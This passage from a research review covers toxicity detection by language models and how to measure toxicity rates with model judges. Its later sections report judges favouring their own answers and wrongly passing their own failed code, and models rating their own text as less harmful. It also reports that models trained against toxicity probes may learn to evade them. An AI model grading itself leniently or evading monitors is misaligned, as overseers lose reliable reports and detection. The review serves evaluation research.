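The models made larger errors when estimating the opinions of smaller and more narrowly defined groups. Most models were also worse than people at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would disagree about. Turning on a model's reasoning mode often made its estimates less accurate. Amin and colleagues read the reasoning and found that models shifted from predicting opinions to applying a rubric for toxicity. A model that reasons carefully about a definition may therefore be worse at predicting what readers will think.

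### What young people find toxic

In *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues collected Chinese texts that young people find toxic and adults do not. Over 15 days, 66 people aged 13 to 21 submitted hurtful messages they had received online. Three adult researchers kept only the messages they considered harmless, which left 1,794. Each participant also labelled 300 texts that adults had marked non-toxic in public datasets, which added another 3,298.

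The researchers tested detectors on 3,588 of these texts and an equal number that both groups considered harmless. Perspective classified 44.0% correctly and GPT-4o 61.0%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 63.4% when the researchers told it that the reader was young, and to 67.7% when they also gave it details such as the reader's age and gender and who had sent the message. GLM-4, a Chinese model, reached 73.2% after training on the dataset.

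These scores are weak evidence of whether the models understood the texts, because a detector that judged exactly as the adults did would call every text harmless and score 50%. GPT-4o's mistakes are more informative. Most of the harmful texts it missed were short, indirect criticism, such as "Actually, everyone knows whether you've worked hard or not." It also flagged harmless jokes, venting and opinions on sensitive subjects such as feminism.

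The 73.2% may be too high. All the harmless texts came from the public datasets, and Li and colleagues treated those texts as messages from strangers, so a model trained on this data could learn that a message from a parent or friend is always toxic. Each public text also seems to have had only one young rater, so the labels don't show how far young people agree. They probably disagree a good deal, since older and female participants were more likely to call a text toxic.

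### Defining toxicity by the stress it causes

If the same sentence hurts one reader and amuses another, toxicity may not be a property of the sentence. *Redefining Toxicity* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) defines toxic speech as speech that causes stress by violating the accepted morality and norms of communication in its context. Both the stress and the violation are necessary. Bad news isn't toxic, even though it causes stress, because it breaks no norm. An obscene insult in Chinese does break a norm, but it isn't toxic when the reader doesn't know Chinese, because it causes that reader no stress.

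Since they could not measure stress directly, Berezin and colleagues used the replies to a post as a substitute:

PONOS = number of negative replies / total number of replies.

The name stands for "Proportion Of Negative Observed Sentiments". A post with four negative replies out of seven scores 0.57, and a post counts as toxic if it scores at least 0.5. The researchers applied this to r/BlackPeopleTwitter, a large Reddit forum whose rules encourage African American English. They used a Qwen 3 model to classify the replies, then tested how well different methods could predict the label from the post.

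| Method | F1 for toxic posts |
|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.33 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 70B, direct verdict | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 70B trained on the forum, direct verdict | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 70B, predicted replies | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 70B trained on the forum, predicted replies | 0.69 |
| Small model trained to predict PONOS | 0.59 |

The best method had Llama write likely replies to a post and then counted the negative ones. It worked only after Llama had learned from the forum's own conversations how people there respond.

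The gap between 0.69 and 0.33 exaggerates the advantage because the two best methods, unlike the moderation tools, had learned to predict negative replies. The gap also depends on the cut-off of 0.5. When predicting the exact share of negative replies, the best method had an average squared error of 0.042, compared with 0.046 for a simple model based on word counts.

A larger problem is that negative replies can simply express disagreement. None of the moderation tools flagged a post saying that employees shouldn't receive pay in proportion to profit, but every reply to it was negative. PONOS therefore counts the post as toxic, though many people would call it an unpopular opinion. A racist joke on a racist forum might get no negative replies, in which case PONOS wouldn't count it as toxic. Berezin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure reflects a community's reaction and not whether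 a post is right or wrong.

Their definition undermines the idea that a model could know from a text alone whether it is toxic, because the model would also need to know who will read the text and what those readers expect. But the model could still have useful knowledge, because it can learn how an audience reacts. Perspective's definition already includes part of this idea, since it refers to readers' likely reactions.

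### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

Berezin and colleagues also looked at posts that drew no negative replies but that every moderation tool flagged. Perspective gave these posts an average score of 0.70. Some were affectionate jokes in African American English, including one about people who remember the online game Neopets. About 62% of the posts contained profanity, so the tools were probably reacting to words that the forum's members use casually.

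Some of those words are reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves to express pride or friendship. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts containing the n-word, the b-word or the f-word (here the anti-gay slur). Six to nine members of the targeted group rated each post. They said whether the slur was reclaimed, whether they would want the post reported as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would want it reported if the author did not.

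The table shows how much the raters agreed on whether the slur was reclaimed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The last two columns show the average gap between Perspective's identity-attack score and the share of raters who wanted the post reported.

| Slur | Agreement among raters | Gap if author is a member | Gap if author is an outsider |
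|---|---|---|---|
| b-word | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| f-word | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| n-word | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Perspective's scores for the n-word match the raters' answers fairly well when the author is not Black and badly when the author is Black. No detector that sees only the text could match both sets of answers, because the raters judged the same words differently depending on who wrote them.

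*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose models and four moderation models, all from 2024 or earlier, on these posts. Cohen's kappa between each model and the majority of raters ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and for the n-word it was negative for nearly every model. A model that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right on about 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were right more often, and only with definitions in the prompt. One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

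Chance and Chang conclude that the models fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. The raters' disagreement weakens this conclusion. Their agreement about the n-word was no better than chance, so the majority label is close to arbitrary and even an excellent model could hardly match it. WildGuard's failure is clearer because it flags every reclaimed use and so doesn't distinguish between uses.

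Telling a model who wrote a post doesn't reliably help it judge whether the post is harmful. According to *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), three models had an F1 of at most 0.39 on posts containing slurs, even when the prompt said the author belonged to the group the slurs refer to. They did better when the prompt also asked them to reason step by step about the author's identity.

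### Quoted abuse and specialized settings

Models also make mistakes when the information they need is in the text. One post in Chance and colleagues' collection strings together slurs to mock the people who use them, then condemns those people directly. Perspective's score was 0.62 higher than the share of raters who would report the post if its author belonged to the group. By the same measure, its score was 0.70 too high for a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once that used the British slang word for cigarettes. Prompted models also struggle with quoted abuse, as Llama-3 did on HateCheck.

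Language that sounds toxic can also be harmless in specialized forums. A programmer can call code garbage, and a gamer who types "I'll kill you" usually means in the game. There is little evidence on how well models handle such settings. Li and colleagues cite a test by Mishra and Chatterjee (2024) in which ChatGPT, without further training, correctly classified 60% of comments from the software site GitHub. ChatGPT was an early model then, and it is unclear how well today's models would do on GitHub comments or game chat. A detector tuned on other kinds of text may transfer poorly, since even MULI lost accuracy when it moved from one collection of chatbot prompts to another.

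### What a definition can repair

A supplied definition helps most when a model understands a text but doesn't know which standard to apply. The definition can specify whether friendly swearing counts as toxic, as in LATTE's test on ParaDetox, whether a one-sided political opinion does, and whose reaction matters. If a model ranks comments correctly by toxicity but sets the cut-off in the wrong place, adjusting the cut-off or adding a few labelled examples may work better than more instructions.

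Chance and Chang's experiment shows that definitions give limited help. Explaining reclaimed and derogatory uses raised the F1 for recognizing reclaimed slurs by 0.11 to 0.27 in four models but lowered it in two others. One of the four that improved was ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, which was told in its prompt that reclaimed language was allowed. Its average estimate of the probability that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model mostly became more lenient, and at best slightly better at telling the two uses apart.

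The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their verdicts. The word "reclamatory" from the new prompt became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a slur was derogatory. An explanation that repeats the definition is therefore weak evidence that the model applied it.

A definition of toxic language doesn't help a model recognize that a word is British slang or that a sentence quotes someone else. Better training or an explanatory note might fix these gaps in knowledge or reading. A definition also doesn't identify who wrote an anonymous post, but that information is missing, and a careful person would have the same difficulty. The models' failure on microaggressions in RTP-LX looks like a gap in knowledge, because the models had the same written instructions as the raters.

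Researchers could separate these causes by giving people and models the same definition and the same background about the author and audience. If the people then agree with one another but the model still differs, the model probably interpreted the text or applied the definition incorrectly. If the model now agrees with them, the earlier disagreement came from the definition or the missing background, and researchers could find out which by supplying one at a time. If the people still disagree with one another, no single verdict is correct, and the most useful answer is an estimate of how many people, and which ones, would find the text toxic.

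## Whether a model's toxicity score can serve as a measurement

Researchers often want to know how frequently a chatbot writes something toxic, or whether a new version does so less often than the old one. They can estimate this rate by running a detector on a large sample of the chatbot's output and counting the flags. But a detector that recognizes toxic text well can still get the rate badly wrong, and the size of the error can differ from one chatbot to the next.

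### From flags to a rate

Hu and colleagues reported that the MULI detector caught 81.2% of the toxic texts in ToxicChat and flagged 1% of the harmless ones. Suppose a detector with those error rates is run on 100,000 of a system's texts, of which 1% are toxic. It would flag 812 of the 1,000 toxic texts and 990 of the 99,000 harmless ones. The measured toxicity rate would be 1.8%, nearly twice the true rate, and only 45% of the flagged texts would be toxic.

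The reported rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

reported rate = true rate × true positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate.

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

In the example, this is (0.01802 − 0.01) / (0.812 − 0.01) = 0.01, or 1%.

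*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to model judges. It shows that the raw count is too high when the thing counted is rare and too low when it is common. For the detector above, false alarms and misses cancel out when the true rate is about 5% (0.01 / (0.01 + 0.188)). If new training lowered a system's true rate from 10% to 1%, the reported rate would fall from 9.0% to 1.8%, so a 90% reduction would look like an 80% reduction.

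False positives matter even more when violations are rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a model to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1%, and the model catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, the estimate will be 0.19%. The team therefore writes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives.

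Sampling several continuations per prompt also raises the chance of at least one false alarm per prompt. RealToxicityPrompts uses 25. If 1% of nontoxic continuations are wrongly flagged and the errors are independent, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have at least one continuation flagged for about 22% of prompts (1 − 0.99^25).

The correction depends on error rates that researchers have to estimate from human-labelled texts. Suppose they use 1,000 harmless texts and 100 toxic ones. Even if the detector then labels an unlimited number of texts, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2% to 1.8% around the corrected rate of 1%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. Labelling 1,000 random texts by hand and counting the toxic ones would give a narrower interval, about 0.4% to 1.6%. In this example, the detector saves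 labelling work only if researchers can reuse its error rates, for instance to produce daily counts or compare many systems.

The correction can't recover problems that a detector never flags. If the detector flags nothing, the corrected rate is zero or less. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of model judges that check agents carrying out transactions, a judge flagged no faults in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

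### Comparing two systems

Reusing a detector's error rates assumes that they are the same for every system's text. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found an exception when it tested detectors on texts that six language models had written about 34 identity groups. Perspective, one of the detectors, wrongly flagged 18.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts and 53.7% of GPT-4's. Part of the reason is that 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's.

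The F1 scores in the same study imply that Perspective caught about 94% of GPT-3.5's hateful texts and 98% of GPT-4's. The table uses these figures to show what share of each model's texts, excluding refusals, would count as hateful. The shares are high because half of the prompts asked for something negative and two thirds of the attempts used a jailbreak.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
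| Human labels | 72% | 31% |
| Perspective's flags | 73% | 67% |
| Flags corrected with GPT-3.5's error rates | 72% | 65% |
| Flags corrected with each model's own error rates | 72% | 31% |

According to the human labels, GPT-4 wrote hateful text less than half as often as GPT-3.5. Perspective's flags make the two look similar, and a correction based on GPT-3.5 barely helps because it subtracts too few false alarms. The last row matches the human labels exactly because its error rates come from the same texts, and with a new sample the match would be close but not exact.

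A shared correction can even put the wrong model ahead. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had model judges mark two models' answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones: its true positive rate was only 0.09 above its false positive rate, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this difference, so when the difference is small, any mistake in the error rates is greatly magnified.

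Giving each model its own error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. A method called PPI++ did better by starting from human labels:

estimate = rate in the human-labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate in all texts − judge's rate in the labelled sample).

If people find 2% of a labelled sample toxic, and the judge flags 3% of that sample and 4% of all texts, then λ = 0.5 gives an estimate of 2.5%. When the judge is poor, the method sets λ close to zero, so the estimate relies on the human labels. In the biology comparison, the method correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated its lead at about 15 points instead of 4.8. The labelled sample must come from the system under test, so each new system needs new labels.

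Model judges can also favour a system because of its style. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judges which of two answers was safer, on prompts about toxicity, self-harm and other subjects. In one test, the two answers were identical except that one began with an apology. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time, while Command R Plus nearly always called it a tie. In a more realistic test, adding apologies to all of one system's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Judges that agreed more with human raters were not reliably less affected, so high agreement on one dataset doesn't rule out this problem. The judges are all from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less easily swayed.

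### When a model grades its own text

Using the same model to write and judge text is also a problem, because a model that doesn't recognize a stereotype as insulting is more likely to write it and will miss it when it checks the text.

Suppose a model's 10,000 answers include 10 crude insults and 40 veiled ones. If the model recognizes 90% of crude insults but only 20% of veiled ones, and raises no false alarms, it will count 9 + 8 = 17 toxic answers. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, it would catch 55%. Dividing 17 by 0.55 to correct for missed insults gives about 31 toxic answers instead of 50, because the model's own insults are mostly the kind it misses. LATTE's neutrality tests would not reveal this problem, since a questionnaire about aggression or politics doesn't show which insults a model overlooks.

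Besides sharing blind spots, models can favour their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models check answers against lists of yes-or-no criteria. On coding problems, where running the code gives the correct verdict, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. When cases were grouped by difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. GPT-5 judged about 97% of the criteria correctly overall, so even a 20-fold difference may amount to a modest number of errors. On a test of following simple instructions, models' preference for their own answers was small, and statistically clear for only two models.

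The same study also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 scored itself about 5 points higher than expected from its general strictness, and the smallest Gemma model scored itself 11 points higher. The two Llama models showed no strong preference for their own answers. Models favoured themselves more on criteria that describe something an answer should not do. "Contains an insult" is such a criterion, so self-grading could be especially risky for toxicity, although Pombal and colleagues did not test that. They had no human verdicts on these conversations either, and used the majority vote of five models as the reference.

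A model sometimes appears to favour its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model could be right to prefer its own answers to a much weaker model's every time. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that capable models' preference for their own answers often reflects better quality. But it also reports that stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to choose their own answer when it was wrong and the alternative was right. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes a way to separate a model's preference for its own model family from differences in answer quality, without needing a correct score for every answer.

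There is less evidence from safety scoring. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate the same essay as less harmful when the conversation makes it look like their own work. Judging the essay in a fresh conversation largely avoids this. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests chatbots that act as counsellors, checked whether judges favour models from their own family and reports no such bias. Its main judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a Gemini judge on 60% of GPT-3.5's replies and 62% of Gemini 2.5's. This is a weak test of favouritism, because agreement rates don't show which judge was more lenient towards which family. The bigger concern is that the two judges disagreed about harm in roughly 40% of these replies.

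Using a judge from another family keeps a model from grading its own text, but the judge may still miss the same kinds of toxicity as the writer. Every model in RTP-LX did poorly on microaggressions, for example, so replacing one with another would not have fixed that weakness. Panels have the same limitation. Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

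### Training against a toxicity score

Developers who can measure toxicity will want to train models to lower the score. This can ruin the measurement, because a model may learn to score low while remaining toxic in ways the detector misses. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* tests whether this happens to probes. Gemma-3-1B, a small base model, wrote five responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A probe scored them, and DPO then trained the model to prefer the response with the lowest toxicity score over the one with the highest. A second version averaged the scores of ten probes, and a third used a text classifier instead.

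Before training, 23% of the model's responses were toxic. After training, the researchers tested the probes used in training, probes not used in training, and new probes trained on the changed model's vectors.

| Source of the training scores | Toxic responses | AUC, probes used in training | AUC, unused probes | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
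| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probes still worked, including those that had guided the training. Surprisingly, they worked better than they did after training with the text classifier. The researchers suggest that using probe scores to choose the preferred responses helps preserve the model features that the probes detect.

A simpler explanation is that the training gave the model little opportunity to learn to evade the probes. The original model wrote all the responses before training began, so the probes never rewarded a new kind of evasion. The paper cites a study by Gupta and Jenner (2025) in which models learned to evade ordinary linear probes, but that study used reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps producing new text and is scored on it.

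The results are also noisy. Each toxicity rate comes from a single training run and 100 test prompts, so the difference between 11% and 15% is four responses. The comparison favours the text classifier, because it both chose training pairs and measured the final toxicity.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model to imitate toxic comments, as might happen with unfiltered web data, and added the probe's score as a penalty:

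loss = prediction loss + λ × p(toxic).

The share of responses that became toxic was 38% without the penalty and 35% with it, whether the researchers used one probe or ten. The probes used in training had an AUC of 0.942 with one probe and 0.958 with ten, slightly below the 0.974 of probes on the model trained without a penalty. New probes reached 0.973 in the one-probe case and 0.957 in the ten-probe case, so the toxicity information was still in the model's vectors.

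Using ten probes therefore had little practical benefit. After DPO, it improved detection by the unused probes but did not lower toxicity, and after the second kind of training it neither improved detection nor lowered toxicity. The researchers conclude that retraining a probe usually makes a larger set unnecessary. But the labels for retraining came from the text classifier, so the new probes would probably miss any insults that the classifier misses.

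After training, a probe can still have a high AUC but give the wrong rate of toxic responses. The researchers believe that training lowered the probe's scores for both toxic and harmless text while mostly preserving their order. Suppose toxic responses used to score 0.8 and harmless ones 0.3, and after training they score 0.45 and 0.1. The probe still ranks every toxic response above every harmless one, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it now classifies them all as harmless.

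### Checks for a sound evaluation

An evaluation should state its definition of toxicity, its cut-off, and what the toxicity rate is a percentage of, such as posts or views. If one post in a hundred is toxic and gets 1,000 views while the others get 10 each, the rate is 1% by posts but about 50% by views. Dobi and colleagues keep numbered versions of their policies and prompts, and periodically relabel older samples so that a change in the rules doesn't look like a change in behaviour.

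People should label a sample from every language and domain that the evaluation covers. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that judges' consistency varies with the safety criterion, the language and the style of the text, so a check on English forum posts doesn't show how well a judge works on Thai customer service messages. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) provides a good example. A person who could not see the judge's verdicts labelled 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two, and agreed closely with the judge about unsafe answers (a kappa of 0.86). Toxicity would need more than one annotator, because people disagree about it so much.

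A random sample may contain too few toxic texts to estimate how many the judge misses. Pinterest's system therefore samples risky content more often and gives those items less weight in the estimate, so an item that is ten times as likely to be sampled counts a tenth as much. With the same labelling budget, this method increased the share of rule-breaking items in the samples by 6 to 11 times without biasing the estimate.

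The report should give the judge's true and false positive rates, with their uncertainty, for each system it compares. If the two rates are close together, or differ between systems, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

The judge should come from a different model family than the system under test and should not have supplied that system's training signal. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls it a conflict of interest for a model to evaluate a safety-filtered version of itself. A second judge from a third family can reveal some of the first judge's peculiarities, though the two may also agree because they share a blind spot.

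Finally, researchers should keep the judge's version, prompt and settings fixed for as long as they compare its scores. The individual models that Dobi and colleagues tested differed by more than ten percentage points in the share of violations they caught, so replacing the judge could easily look like a change in toxicity. If researchers must change versions, they should run both on the same human-labelled texts and estimate the error rates again. They can keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights, but not of an online service such as Perspective, which is about to close.
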